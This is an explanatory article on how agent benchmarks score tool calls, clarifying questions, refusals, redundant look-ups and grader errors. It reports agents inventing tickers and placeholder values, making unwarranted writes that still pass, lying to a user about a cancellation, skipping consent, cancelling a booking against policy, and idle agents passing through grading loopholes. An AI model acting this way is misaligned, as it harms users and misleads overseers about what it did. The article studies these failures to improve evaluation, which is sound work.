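Instructions can matter much more in other settings. Scale AI's *HiL-Dynamics* tests whether coding agents know when to ask a person for help. Customised instructions raised the share of tasks that OpenAI's Codex solved in at least one of three attempts from 7% to 53%. Similar tuning raised Anthropic's Claude Code only from 3% to 15%. A score for restraint therefore applies to a model together with its prompt and surrounding software, and may change a lot if either changes.

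### Newer ToolSandbox scores

Recent studies have run much newer models on ToolSandbox, but they mostly report a single overall score for each model. In 2026, Hwang and colleagues tested models on 207 of the ToolSandbox scenarios. GPT-4.1 scored 0.724 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.701. Nine open-weight models scored from 0.420 (Qwen3.5-2B) to 0.726 (gpt-oss-120b).

Like the 2024 figures, these scores are averages that include partial credit, but they are on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1's 0.724 is close to the 73.0 that GPT-4o scored in 2024. But the newer test used only a fifth of the scenarios, so the similar scores don't show that the two models are equally good.

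Hwang and colleagues separately apply their cutoff of 0.55 to count how many scenarios a model solved. gpt-oss-120b, which averaged 0.726, solved 80.7% of scenarios in at least one of three runs and 70.5% in all three. Those percentages aren't comparable with the 2024 averages.

The choice of measure also affects how premature action is scored. In one of the 2026 runs, the user asked for a reminder without saying what it was for. The agent saved one with the text "Reminder" instead of asking, and scored 0.500. A run that asked first scored 1.000. An average gives the run with the unwarranted call half credit, while the cutoff counts it as a failure.

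In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) reported success rates on a different sample of 200 ToolSandbox scenarios. A basic GPT-5.4 agent succeeded on 59%, GPT-4.1 on 49% and Llama 4 Maverick on 38%. GPT-4.1's 49% can't be compared directly with its 0.724 in the other study, because that score is an average that includes partial credit.

The two studies don't give separate scores for unsolvable scenarios, so they can't show whether the weakness from 2024 has gone away. Hwang and colleagues provide partial evidence in their analysis of 138 failed scenarios from three models that had received the correct next tool as a suggestion at every turn. The main error was a missing call in 59 of these scenarios and an unnecessary call in 22.

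Mistral-Small-3.2-24B made 14 unnecessary-call errors and 10 missing-call errors, while gpt-oss-20b made 3 and 35. Their overall scores in this test were fairly close, at 0.682 and 0.643. Telling both models to be more careful about calling tools might help Mistral-Small-3.2-24B but would probably hurt gpt-oss-20b.

The two ToolSandbox studies and *Asking Earns Nothing* did not test any Claude or Gemini models. The Claude and Gemini scores on unsolvable scenarios in the table above come from models that Anthropic and Google replaced long ago. The newest OpenAI model in the three studies is GPT-5.4, which is no longer the company's latest.

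## How can an agent pass after a call it should not have made?

An agent can make an unwarranted call and still pass a BFCL conversation because the checker skips the turn on which the agent should have asked or refused, and later comparisons may not reveal the call. Zhao and colleagues looked for such passes by comparing how often a model passed with how often it made the appropriate kind of move.

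### An order for an unnamed company

*Asking Earns Nothing* tests ten models on the earlier example of an order for shares in an unnamed company. In the run below, GPT-5.4 was also told not to ask questions or refuse.

| Turn | What the user wants | What the agent does | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail missing | 100 shares at $150, company not named | Orders shares in "PROM", a ticker it made up, and the simulator rejects the order | Skips the turn |
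| Detail supplied | Shares in Apple (AAPL) | Orders 100 Apple shares at $150 | Finds the expected order |
| Later turns | To see the order, cancel it and log out | Does all three | Finds the expected results |

The run with the invented ticker passed. Without the added instruction, GPT-5.4 asked which stock the user meant, and that run also passed with the same official score.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with two runs. One is the run with the placeholder "my_token", mentioned earlier. In the other, a tool was missing, and the agent called a different one with values such as "1234567890" and "card123". In both, the agent recovered on the next turn and passed. Most invented values are harder to spot. Across the seven models that *Asking Earns Nothing* scored, only 1.4% of attempted writes on incomplete turns contained an empty string or an explicit marker such as "TBD".

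*Critical-State RL* explains that when BFCL restores a missing tool, the turn contains no new user request, only a fixed message announcing that the tool is now available.

The duplicate share order described earlier is a case where this arrangement does expose an unwarranted call. xLAM-2-8b ordered 150 Tesla shares with the withheld tool, then repeated the order once the tool was back. The account ended up with two orders where the reference had one, and a state comparison can detect that difference. The duplicate also implies that the simulator carried out the first order and that the tool was missing only from the list the agent could see.

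Many other writes have no further effect when repeated. Kovalenko and Redchych ran all 128 functions in BFCL's multi-turn services and found 49 that write. For 33 of those, repeating the call changed nothing further in any state they tried. Cancelling an order is one of them, because the second attempt fails and changes nothing. An agent that cancels an order one turn too early can therefore cancel it again at the right turn, and the state will match.

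A correct guess can do worse than an invalid one. Qwen3.6-27B guessed that the user wanted Apple shares, and the order went through. When the user named Apple on the next turn, the model had nothing left to buy and made no call. It failed because the reference included a call on that turn. It would probably have passed that turn if it had looked up the order, because the checker accepts results from earlier turns.

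### Gold Action Recall

Zhao and colleagues' measure, Gold Action Recall or GAR, is the share of conversations in which the agent makes the required kind of move at least once. That move is to ask when a detail is missing, refuse when a tool is missing and otherwise call a tool:

GAR = conversations with the required move on at least one turn / all conversations.

Accuracy is the share of conversations that pass BFCL's checker, and recall is the share in which the agent makes the required move. If an agent had to make that move to pass, accuracy could never exceed recall, because every passing conversation would contain the move. When accuracy is higher, some conversations must have passed without it.

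On the 200 `miss_func` conversations, where a tool is missing, xLAM-2-8b had a recall of 10.0% and an accuracy of 73.5%, so it refused in 20 conversations and passed 147. Between 127 and 147 conversations therefore passed without an explicit refusal, depending on how many of the 20 with a refusal also passed.

Recall above accuracy, however, doesn't show that every passing run contained the right move. GPT-5.4 refused in 131 of the same 200 conversations and passed 104, but some of those 104 could be among the 69 in which it never refused. *Asking Earns Nothing* looked at individual runs instead of totals. GPT-5.4 passed 73 of the paper's 223 incomplete conversations, and in 12 of those 73 (16.4%) it had attempted a write on the skipped turn. The share was 31.3% for Qwen3.6-27B and 45.1% for gemma-4-E4B-it.

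Recall far above accuracy usually indicates a different problem, in which the agent chooses the right kind of action but carries it out incorrectly. Granite-3.2-8B made a tool call in 96.0% of complete conversations but passed only 9.0% of them. Recall on these conversations is a weak measure of judgement, because a model that called tools indiscriminately would score 100%.

### Models ask more readily than they refuse

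The table shows recall and accuracy as percentages of 200 conversations in each category. The "minimum" columns give the smallest possible number of passes without the required move, calculated as above.

| Model | Missing tool: refuses | Passes | Minimum | Missing detail: asks | Passes | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-8b | 10.0 | 73.5 | 127 | 19.5 | 65.5 | 92 |
| xLAM-2-70b | 17.0 | 76.5 | 119 | 8.5 | 74.5 | 132 |
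| Hammer-2.1-7B | 0.0 | 27.5 | 55 | 0.5 | 22.0 | 43 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.5 | 42.0 | 77 | 76.0 | 42.5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0 | 41.0 | 2 | 84.0 | 36.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.5 | 52.0 | 0 | 44.0 | 41.5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.5 | 45.5 | 0 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 0 |

xLAM-2-70b has the highest accuracy of the seven in both categories, although it rarely asks or refuses. The xLAM models show the same pattern at every size. From the smallest to the largest, accuracy on missing-tool conversations rises from 35.0% to 76.5%, but recall never exceeds 17.0%. The larger models are much better at finishing these tasks and hardly any better at saying that a tool is missing.

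Gemini 3 Pro made the required move far more often but passed many fewer conversations. Its accuracy on complete conversations was only 41.5%, so its low scores here seem to come mainly from errors in the ordinary work in the rest of the conversation.

Most general-purpose models ask much more often than they refuse. Qwen3-8B asked in 84.0% of conversations with a missing detail but refused in only 40.0% of those with a missing tool. gpt-oss-20b asked in 76.0% and refused in 3.5%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that asking resembles ordinary conversation, while refusing goes against training that rewards a model for making calls. A missing tool is also harder to notice, as explained earlier.

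Zhao and colleagues didn't examine the models' training, so their explanation remains a hypothesis, but an experiment in *Critical-State RL* supports part of it. Chen and colleagues at Salesforce trained a Gemma model on examples of the turn right after a missing tool returns, when the correct move is to call it. The model then called the tool too readily and stopped refusing when it should have, and its accuracy fell by 6 percentage points. Reinforcement learning on the same turn, which scored the model's own attempts, preserved the refusals and raised accuracy from 14.0% to 28.3%.

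GPT-5.4 and xLAM-2-70b don't fit the pattern, since both refused more often than they asked a question. GPT-5.4's result may be partly due to how Zhao and colleagues recognise questions.

### How many of these runs contained an unwarranted call?

The 127 xLAM-2-8b passes had no explicit refusal, but the agent may not have made an unwarranted call in all of them. It might have only looked something up on the skipped turn, or described the problem in words the classifier didn't recognise.

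Zhao and colleagues therefore audited 200 runs from several models. They report that xLAM-2-8b called the withheld tool in 72 of the 78 missing-tool misses they examined (92.3%). The two raters were separate runs of the same language model, Claude Opus 4.7. They agreed on all 78 cases, but they may well make the same mistakes.

The appendix makes the 92.3% rate hard to interpret. It lists only 48 xLAM missing-tool runs in the sample, so some of the 78 probably came from other models. It also describes those 48 as cases of over-calling. If Zhao and colleagues selected them for that reason, the rate is weak evidence about xLAM's runs in general. Most importantly, the raters labeled the withheld tool as having "fired late", and another passage places the call on the turn where BFCL adds its own message. That message could be the one announcing that the tool is available again, in which case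 the call is correct.

An automatic detector gives a lower figure. It flags calls to tools outside the agent's list and calls containing values the agent hasn't been given. On the turns where xLAM-2-8b should have refused, it flagged a call in 86 of the 200 conversations (43.0%). This figure covers every conversation instead of a selected sample, but the detector would miss an unwarranted write that used an available tool and known values.

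Other models seldom call the missing tool by name. *Asking Earns Nothing* counted 343 attempted writes on missing-tool turns by the seven models it tested, and only five used the withheld tool. The rest used other tools. Some were legitimate workarounds, but most of the ones the study could replay didn't reach the intended result. The study didn't test xLAM, which may behave differently.

Zhao and colleagues also tested what happens without the unwarranted call. Whenever the detector flagged a call on the skipped turn, they replaced it with a fixed message saying that the agent couldn't proceed yet. Accuracy rose in 11 of 12 combinations of model and category and did not change in the other. For xLAM-2-8b on missing-tool conversations, it rose from 73.5% to 82.0%, a net gain of 17 passes. So BFCL does penalise some of these calls through the damage they cause. But the detector had flagged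 calls in 86 conversations, which suggests that the call did not change the result in most of them.

Kovalenko and Redchych rescored logged runs more strictly, failing any that contained a destructive call the reference didn't make or a repeated write that had an additional effect. xLAM-2-8b's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 50.0% on conversations with a missing tool and from 64.5% to 47.5% on those with a missing detail. In the missing-tool category, 44 of its 144 original passes contained at least one such call.

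Not all of those calls happened because something was missing, since the same rule also lowered xLAM-2-8b's score on complete conversations by 14.5 points, or 29 passes. The missing tool may therefore account for only about 15 of the 44. Even so, the rule changes which model scores higher. In all four multi-turn categories, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was behind xLAM-2-8b on the official score and ahead after the rescoring.

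### A different gap on τ²-bench

Accuracy also exceeds recall on τ²-bench, but the cause there can be harmless. For tasks that require tool calls, Zhao and colleagues measure recall by whether the agent's calls match those in the reference solution, including their arguments. The airline reward, as described earlier, doesn't require this match, so an agent can pass with different calls.

Gemini 3 Pro matched the reference calls on 44.2% of the 43 airline tasks that list any, but passed 81.4% of them. At least 16 of its 35 passes did not match the reference calls. For example, an agent might open a booking directly when the reference looks up the customer first, and skipping that lookup does not change the database. GPT-5 happened to score 79.1% on both measures.

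xLAM-2-8b and Hammer-2.1-7B matched the reference on none of the 43 tasks but passed 16 each. In all 16, the reference contained only read calls. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models made the right kind of move but took a different path, unlike on BFCL, where they should have asked or refused.

Their other results suggest a less favourable explanation for these two models. Neither model made any writes in the airline or retail tasks. Both also passed all seven airline tasks with no expected action, bringing each model's total to 23 of 50. In all 23, an idle agent would leave the correct database. Both models scored 5.3% overall in retail.

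xLAM-2-8b passed 29.8% of the retail tasks in a separate test in which it also played the user. The change of simulated user might explain some of that difference, but the model's tool calls may also have failed to work in the main test. If so, its 16 airline passes came from the loophole for idle agents, not from sensible alternative lookups. Gemini 3 Pro is better evidence for the alternative-lookup explanation, because it also passed most of the tasks that required changes.

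### How far to trust the recall figures

Zhao and colleagues recognise tool calls by their syntax and the other moves by phrases in the text. Each message gets only one label, and if several fit, a tool call takes priority, followed by a refusal, a question and a request for confirmation. Suppose the agent replies, "I can't place the order without a ticker. Which company do you mean?" The agent has asked a good question, but the rule would probably label the message a refusal, so it wouldn't count towards recall for a missing detail.

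Misclassified replies may help explain GPT-5.4's low score for asking. Zhao and colleagues found a question in only 44.0% of its missing-detail conversations. Yet in *Asking Earns Nothing*, the model attempted a write on just 11.4% of the turns where a detail was missing, so many of its replies may have been requests for information that the classifier labelled as something else. A message that contains both a call and a question is also counted as a call. Counting these messages as questions instead raised recall by 1.5 to 4.5 points for the four models Zhao and colleagues checked.

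The requirement to refuse is also stricter than BFCL's own requirement. According to *Asking Earns Nothing*, BFCL accepts a clarifying question or another reply in words, as long as the agent makes no tool call. An agent that responds to a missing tool by asking the user how to proceed meets BFCL's requirement, but it may count as a miss in Zhao and colleagues' figures.

Counting a move anywhere in the conversation, by contrast, overstates recall. Qwen3-8B asked a question at some point in 84.0% of missing-detail conversations, but only 66.0% had one on the turn where the detail was missing. xLAM-2-8b refused at some point in 10.0% of missing-tool conversations, but only 4.5% had a refusal on the relevant turn. About 138 of its 147 passes therefore lacked a refusal on that turn, which strengthens the case against its official score.

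An agent can raise its recall by refusing at the wrong time. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues withdrew the first suspicious call in each conversation, whichever turn it was on, and told the model not to call a tool on that turn. ToolACE-2-8B's recall on missing-tool conversations rose from 12.5% to 48.5%, but its accuracy fell by 15.5 points. In 43 of the 74 conversations where it newly refused, it refused only on turns where it should have called a tool. Recall is therefore most useful alongside accuracy and a check that the agent refused on the right turn.

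Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that someone who cares only about completion may reasonably accept a run in which the agent recovers from a bad call, but note that a safety-critical use would call for rejecting it. In the share-order example, the simulator rejected the invented ticker and the user eventually got the right order. If the agent had guessed a valid ticker for the wrong company, the extra order would normally have shown up in the account and caused the run to fail.

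But a matching state shows only that the call did no damage the simulator records. Kovalenko and Redchych point out that BFCL's function for contacting customer support changes nothing in the simulated world. An agent could use it on a skipped turn to send a complaint with an invented booking number, and the state would still match, even though a real support team would have received the complaint.

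## How can unnecessary calls that change nothing be counted?

Comparing final states cannot detect the extra look-ups in Dana's shop, so a benchmark has to examine the calls themselves. It can count them, compare them with a list of expected calls, or have a person or a language model judge which were worth making.

### Counting turns

ToolSandbox measures efficiency by the average number of turns. Each message is a turn, so an extra look-up usually adds two turns, one for the call and one for the result. In the 2024 tests, Claude 3 Opus averaged 11.6 turns and GPT-4o averaged 12.2. Lu and colleagues conclude that Claude 3 Opus was more efficient, although GPT-4o had the higher score.

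Roughly four-fifths of the overall gap in average turns between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o comes from the 224 scenarios with a withheld tool, which neither model could complete. GPT-4o kept going for longer on these, averaging 15.2 turns to Claude 3 Opus's 13.1. On the 808 solvable scenarios the two models were almost level, at about 11.4 and 11.2 turns respectively. The averages are therefore weak evidence of which model wasted more look-ups on ordinary tasks.

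A low turn count can also mean that the agent stopped too soon. Lu and colleagues warn that a model can be "confidently wrong" and finish early without doing what the user asked. Mistral-7B averaged 11.8 turns, about the same as Claude 3 Opus, but scored 29.8 to Opus's 69.2. They advise comparing turn counts only between models with similar scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet scored within two points of one another and averaged 13.7, 13.0 and 12.4 turns, so Sonnet's lower count is better evidence of efficiency. But turn counts don't distinguish a necessary question to the user from a pointless look-up.

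Counting only tool calls leaves out the conversation, but an agent with a low count may still have skipped required actions. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. In the airline tasks, Kimi-K2-Thinking made fewer tool calls per run than GPT-5 (an average of 7.0, compared with 8.7) but omitted more required actions and made more repeated calls. It left out 0.70 required actions per run, compared with 0.30 for GPT-5, and a language model that judged the runs marked it down for repeating identical calls.

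### Comparing a run with the expected calls

A list of expected calls makes it possible to tell missing calls from extra ones. *Benchmarking AI Agents for Hardware Design Automation via MCP Tool Calling* (Liparulo and Pierri, August 2026) uses such lists in its benchmark. The agents use 14 tools to model hardware components, for example by creating a component, adding ports to it and connecting them. Professional users of the original design software helped choose the tasks and ran the expected calls to confirm that they worked.

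The benchmark has four measures:

- **Expected Call Coverage** = expected calls completed / expected calls
- **Extraneous Valid Call Ratio** = successful calls not on the list / all successful calls
- **Tool Failure Rate** = failed calls / all calls
- **No-Call Accuracy** = no-call tasks in which the agent made no call / all no-call tasks

Suppose a task has three expected calls. The agent makes all three, plus two other calls that succeed and one that fails. Its coverage is 100%. Two of its five successful calls were extra, so the extraneous ratio is 40%. One of its six calls failed, so the failure rate is about 17%. No-Call Accuracy doesn't apply, because the task requires calls.

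A call matches an expected call only if it succeeds, uses the right tool and includes all the expected argument values. Each expected call can match only once, so a successful repeat counts as extra. If the agent adds a port to the wrong component, coverage falls and the extraneous ratio rises. The order of calls doesn't affect the matching, since the software rejects a call that comes too early, such as one that connects a port that doesn't exist yet.

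Here are five of the earlier runs in Dana's shop, with one look-up and one cancellation as the expected calls.

| Run | Messages | Expected calls completed | Extra calls among successful calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| No consent | 6 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Triple look-up | 12 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| False report | 6 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Extra change | 10 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 |

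The two runs with the fewest messages are the one in which the agent skipped Dana's consent and the one in which it lied to her about the cancellation. The expected-call measures catch the missing cancellation and the extra look-ups, but not the missing consent. The triple look-up also scores worse on these measures than the extra change to Dana's address, although that change could send a parcel to the wrong place. Liparulo and Pierri acknowledge that their ratio doesn't weight extra calls by severity.

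The extraneous ratio and failure rate also need to be read alongside coverage, because an agent that makes no calls scores zero on both. Something similar happened when Liparulo and Pierri added worked examples to the prompt for Gemma 4 31B. Compared with the model's best prompt without examples, extra calls fell from 2.1% to 0.6% of successful calls, and failures fell from 6.1% to 3.2% of all calls. But coverage also fell, from 95.6% to 57.1%, because the model often failed to act.

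With its best settings, Gemma 4 31B completed 99.0% of expected calls, and only 1.5% of its successful calls were extra. It did less well on the 20 tasks that required no call, making none in 80% of them. gpt-oss-20b made no call in 25% of these tasks, and Llama 3.1 8B made at least one call in every task.

### When the expected path is too narrow

Some of the failures on no-call tasks may have come from sensible checks. In one task, the user asks the agent to add a port called "irq" to a component that doesn't exist, without giving the port's direction or width. A careful agent might look up the component, find that it is missing and tell the user. Under the formula, the agent would fail the task for that look-up, just as it would for inventing the missing values and trying to add the port.

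One of the benchmark's own prompts tells agents that are unsure about an incomplete request to make this kind of check with the inspection tools before deciding what to do. An agent that follows this instruction can lose credit. No model's best setting used that prompt, but the prompt used in the best settings of five of the seven models also refers to arguments that are still missing "after inspection". Liparulo and Pierri don't report inspections and edits separately, so it's unclear how many of the failures were harmless.

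The same problem can affect tasks that refer to earlier work. One user asks the agent to go back to "the RISC-V core" without giving its full name. An agent that remembers the earlier conversation can act at once, but in some tests each task began with an empty history, so the agent would have to list the existing components to find the right one. If the expected calls include only the edits, this necessary look-up counts as extra.

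A benchmark could avoid much of this by reporting extra reads and extra writes separately. It could also list optional reads that don't affect the score. But someone would have to decide which reads are reasonable for each task, and the agent may find a useful one that isn't on the list.

### Asking a model which calls were redundant

A judge can consider why the agent made a call. In ToolTurns, the benchmark of deliberately vague requests, a language model first estimates the smallest number of calls the conversation needed. It then sorts the agent's calls into four groups:

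- **Efficient calls** add information and belong to a minimal route.
- **Redundant calls** repeat earlier work, add nothing or were avoidable.
- **Justified attempts** had a good reason but returned an error or nothing useful.
- **Justified retries** repeat a call because the first result was incomplete or unclear, or because the data may have changed.

The instructions tell the judge to base its decision on the call and what the agent already knew, not on whether the result was useful. This is fairer than checking calls against a reference list when an agent tries a promising search and finds nothing. The judge then gives the whole conversation an efficiency score from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.25. One or two slightly redundant steps reduce the score to 0.75.

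An agent that never uses a tool gets the full 1.0, even if the task required one. The instructions assign that error to a separate relevance score. An efficiency score can therefore reward an agent for doing too little, just as a turn count can. For example, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest efficiency score of nine models, 0.696, and made the fewest calls, 3.6 per conversation, but it resolved only 56.3% of requests, the second-lowest rate. Claude Opus 4.8 made twice as many calls and resolved 69.6%.

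In an example from Gholami and colleagues, a user asked about the Samsung Galaxy S23, but the tool for listing phone brands returned a list that stopped at Lenovo. GPT-5.4-mini called the tool twice, gave up, and called it again for each of the two follow-up questions. It resolved none of the user's three questions but scored 0.75 for efficiency. Opus 4.8 tried other phone records, found them unreliable, said so and answered from its own knowledge. The task-success judge accepted all three of its answers, but Opus 4.8 scored 0.50 for efficiency.

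There is limited evidence that people would agree with the efficiency judge. Gholami and colleagues compared their judges with human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.68 for whether the agent resolved a request. For the quality scores it was 0.53, which they call moderate agreement, but that figure combines efficiency with four other qualities, so agreement on efficiency alone could be higher or lower.

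Cao and colleagues use a similar method in Procedure-Aware Evaluation, a framework for finding agents that reach the right result by improper means. GPT-5 judges whether a run contains redundant calls, irrelevant calls or queries made after the task was complete. Higher scores mean fewer such problems.

| Agent | Retail efficiency | Airline efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.89 | 0.76 |
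| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

GPT-5 was the judge and also ranked first in both domains, so the scores may be biased in its favour. Cao and colleagues tested the judge's "unnecessary call" labels by comparing the agent's actions with the expected ones, and confirmed 60 of 67 labels (89.6%). The test was lenient, because it counted a label as confirmed if the run contained any action that wasn't on the expected list, even if the judge had objected to a different call. The judge had also seen the task's reference information, so the judge and the expected list could both wrongly treat a sensible look-up as unnecessary.

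The comparison can't detect exact repeats of an expected look-up either, because it uses sets of actions, and a set contains each item only once. People checked 150 of the judge's other decisions and agreed with 134 (89.3%), but Cao and colleagues don't give a separate result for repeated calls. Neither check measures how many unnecessary calls the judge missed.

### Calls that fail, and runs that recover

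Final scores can also hide failed calls. In October 2026, Rezaeian and colleagues proposed prefix executability, which tests how far an agent gets before it makes a call that the environment can't carry out. A prefix is the calls from the start of a run up to some point. It is executable if every call uses an available tool, has valid arguments and works in the current state. A program checks this by replaying the calls or examining their recorded results, without a judge or a reference path.

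Their first measure is first-error depth, the position of the first call that fails. If a run has T calls and none fails, the depth is T + 1. From this they calculate three others:

- Trajectory Executability Rate = runs in which every call works / all runs
- normalized area = average of (first-error depth − 1) / T
- Recovery Rate = runs that succeed after a failed call / runs with a failed call

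Suppose a user wants to delete a contact. The agent first passes the contact's phone number to the deletion tool, which rejects the call because it needs an internal identifier. The agent then looks up the identifier and deletes the contact. The first-error depth is 1, so this run scores (1 − 1) / 3 = 0 for normalized area. It also counts as a recovery, since the agent completed the task. A grader that checked only the contact database would treat this run the same as one without the error.

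Such recoveries can make up most of an agent's successes. In one test on 200 BFCL conversations, Llama 4 Maverick received a plan that nobody had checked. Only ten runs had no failed calls, and all ten succeeded. Of the other 190, 138 succeeded, a Recovery Rate of 73%. Overall, 74% of runs succeeded, and 93% of those included at least one failed call.

These measures don't detect redundant calls that succeed. All the calls in Dana's triple look-up succeed, so the run is fully executable. Extra look-ups can also raise the normalized area. Suppose an agent looks up an order and then makes a cancellation call that fails. The normalized area is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. If the agent looks up the order three times before the same failed call, it rises to (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75.

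A failed call isn't always a mistake, either. In ToolSandbox's text-message task, the agent learns what to fix from its failed first attempt to send the message, but that attempt still ends the executable prefix. The Tool Failure Rate in the hardware benchmark has the same limitation. Both measures are better suited to settings where each failed call has serious consequences than to those where trial and error is a reasonable way to learn.

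### Could the agent have managed without the call?

A more direct way to measure tool overuse is to give the model the same task with and without the tool. If it succeeds without the tool, any call it makes when the tool is available was arguably unnecessary. The earlier arithmetic result for Qwen3-8B rests on a similar idea. Whether a call is necessary depends on the model, since one model may reliably do a calculation that another can't.

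Comparing different requests is a poor substitute. In ToolTurns, GPT-5.4-mini handled 28.3% of opening requests without calling any of the web services, and resolved 44.3% of those. Its overall rate of 57.6% implies that it resolved about 63% of the rest. The difference suggests that it sometimes skipped a call it needed. But the model chose when to use a tool, so the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

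Liparulo and Pierri ran a more controlled comparison, though they varied the number of irrelevant tools instead of removing useful ones. They gave agents the same 40 difficult design tasks, first with only the design tools and then with Git and debugging tools added. They also inserted a Git or debugging task after every two design tasks.

| Model | Extra calls, design tools only | Extra calls, more tools and tasks |
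|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0% | 16% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 22% |

Coverage of the expected calls hardly changed, so most of the effect would not have shown up in a success rate alone. But the added tasks also changed the session, so the longer tool list may not explain the whole increase.

In a stateful benchmark, removing a call and checking the result can also mislabel a required safety check as unnecessary, because the check changes the outcome only when it finds a problem. If Dana's agent skipped its first look-up, the cancellation would still go through and the final database would be the same, yet the shop's policy requires the agent to check the order's status before it cancels.

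### When is a second look-up worth making?

Whether a repeated look-up is wasteful depends on the chance that it will reveal something new, the harm it could prevent and its cost. Suppose p is the probability that the order has changed in a way that makes the cancellation wrong, L is the loss that a second look-up would then prevent, and c is the cost of looking. A second look-up is worthwhile on average if

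p × L > c.

If a look-up costs one cent and a wrong cancellation costs $20, it is worth checking the order again when the chance of a change that would make cancelling wrong is above 1 in 2,000. In Dana's simulated shop, only the agent can change the order, so that chance is zero and the second look-up is wasteful if it costs anything at all. In a real shop, the warehouse could dispatch the kettle while Dana is deciding whether to confirm, so the same look-up would be reasonable.

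Unless an agent is told that orders stay fixed during the conversation, it can't be sure that a second look-up is pointless. A benchmark that penalizes repeated calls should therefore either tell the agent how the data can change or, like the ToolTurns judge, consider what the agent knew when it made the call. The ToolTurns instructions allow retries for real-time data but don't mention the cost of a call or the harm a mistake could do.

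Checks after a write raise the same issue. Cao and colleagues count queries made after a task is complete as inefficient. In a simulator where confirmed refunds always go through, the agent learns nothing by looking up the payment afterwards. If a real payment system sometimes confirms refunds that later fail, the extra look-up could keep the agent from misleading the customer.

Some redundant calls are clear enough for a program to count. If an agent repeats a successful look-up with the same arguments, and nothing in the simulated world could have changed in between, the second call can't return anything new. ToolSandbox's tool traces and database snapshots contain most of the information needed to count these calls. Look-ups that differ slightly, or that check something that might have changed, would still need judgement.

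## How often do the graders and simulated users get it wrong?

Two studies from 2026 compared the official grades for agents' runs with the verdicts of people who read those runs. The state graders' results differed from the people's verdicts on about one run in ten in τ²-bench's retail domain, and on nearly one in five or more elsewhere. The simulated user can also spoil a run before grading by inventing a detail or answering a question the agent never asked.

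### An expert audit of 496 runs

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran agents on four benchmarks and had three experts review the complete record of each run. The reviews took about 11 minutes per run. Of the 496 official verdicts, 92 (18.5%) differed from the experts' judgement.

| Benchmark | How it grades | Runs | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
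| τ²-bench, retail | Final database and checks on the replies | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Language-model judge | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Text of the call and simulator state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Language-model judge | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

Most of the τ²-bench errors were false fails. The grader marked eight successful runs as failed and three failed runs as successful (false passes).

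In one run wrongly marked as a failure, a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and know the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. The answer key gave $1,628, which includes reservations the customer had asked to cancel, and the run failed because the reply didn't contain the text "1628". The agent had made all five expected calls and left the database in the right state, so an estimate of skipped calls based on the number of failed runs would wrongly include this one.

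A text search can also pass an agent that should fail. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that output all the data, and it passed 40% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 9.6% of its retail tasks. The agent that did nothing passed 38% and 6.0%.

In one of the false passes, a customer asked to return two orders. The agent transferred the customer to a human without calling the return tool, and the run passed because the unchanged database matched the expected one. The expected database comes from the reference solution, so the reference solution can't have included a return either. The task's author may have forgotten the return, or may have thought a transfer was right because the shop's policy ruled the return out. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't discuss which.

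The paper describes 50 multi-turn BFCL conversations in detail. The checker failed 25 of them, 20 for a state mismatch and five for an empty response. Some mismatches were real failures, such as an omitted action, while others came from punctuation or from fields unrelated to the task. The paper doesn't report how many of the 20 were the agent's fault. It also doesn't split BFCL's 40 disagreements into false passes and false fails, so it doesn't show how often the skipped turns described earlier let a bad run through.

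The audit lists the flight example under retail, although τ²-bench's flights belong to the airline domain, so it's not entirely clear which tasks the 9.8% covers. It also tested only one agent per benchmark, Kimi-K2.6 on τ²-bench and MiniMax-M2.7 on the other three. An agent that takes unusual but valid routes will get more false fails than one that follows the reference solution, so the choice of agent may explain some of the differences between benchmarks.

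Vaghasiya and colleagues also use the audit to promote their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas. After each turn, a program checks facts about the simulated world, such as whether a file exists or a record has changed, and every required check must pass. A language model judges only what the program can't check from the world's state, such as whether the agent gave the user an adequate confirmation, and it can't overrule a failed check. If a call fails, the agent has a limited opportunity to correct it, and the benchmark records these corrections separately.

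Tool-Veritas agreed with experts on 401 of 420 runs (95.5%), which came from six models on 70 tasks. In all 19 errors, it failed a run that the experts considered successful. But the experts considered 365 of the runs successful, so a grader that passed everything would have agreed with them 87% of the time. The tasks and most of the models differ from those in the audit, and Vaghasiya and colleagues say the comparison isn't controlled.

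### A state grader, a judge and a simple rule

Companies that deploy agents usually have no answer key, so they often have a language model read the transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested such a judge on 2,160 runs of τ²-bench. Two models each attempted 90 airline and retail tasks three times under each of four conditions, three of which added safeguards that checked each write before it went through.

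The main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was given the conversation and the tool calls, but not the company's policy or the expected result. It agreed with the state grader on 56.2% of the 2,160 runs. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the state grader failed, and failed only 17 of the runs that the state grader passed. In Im's main example, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy doesn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, the conversation ends politely, and the judge passes the run.

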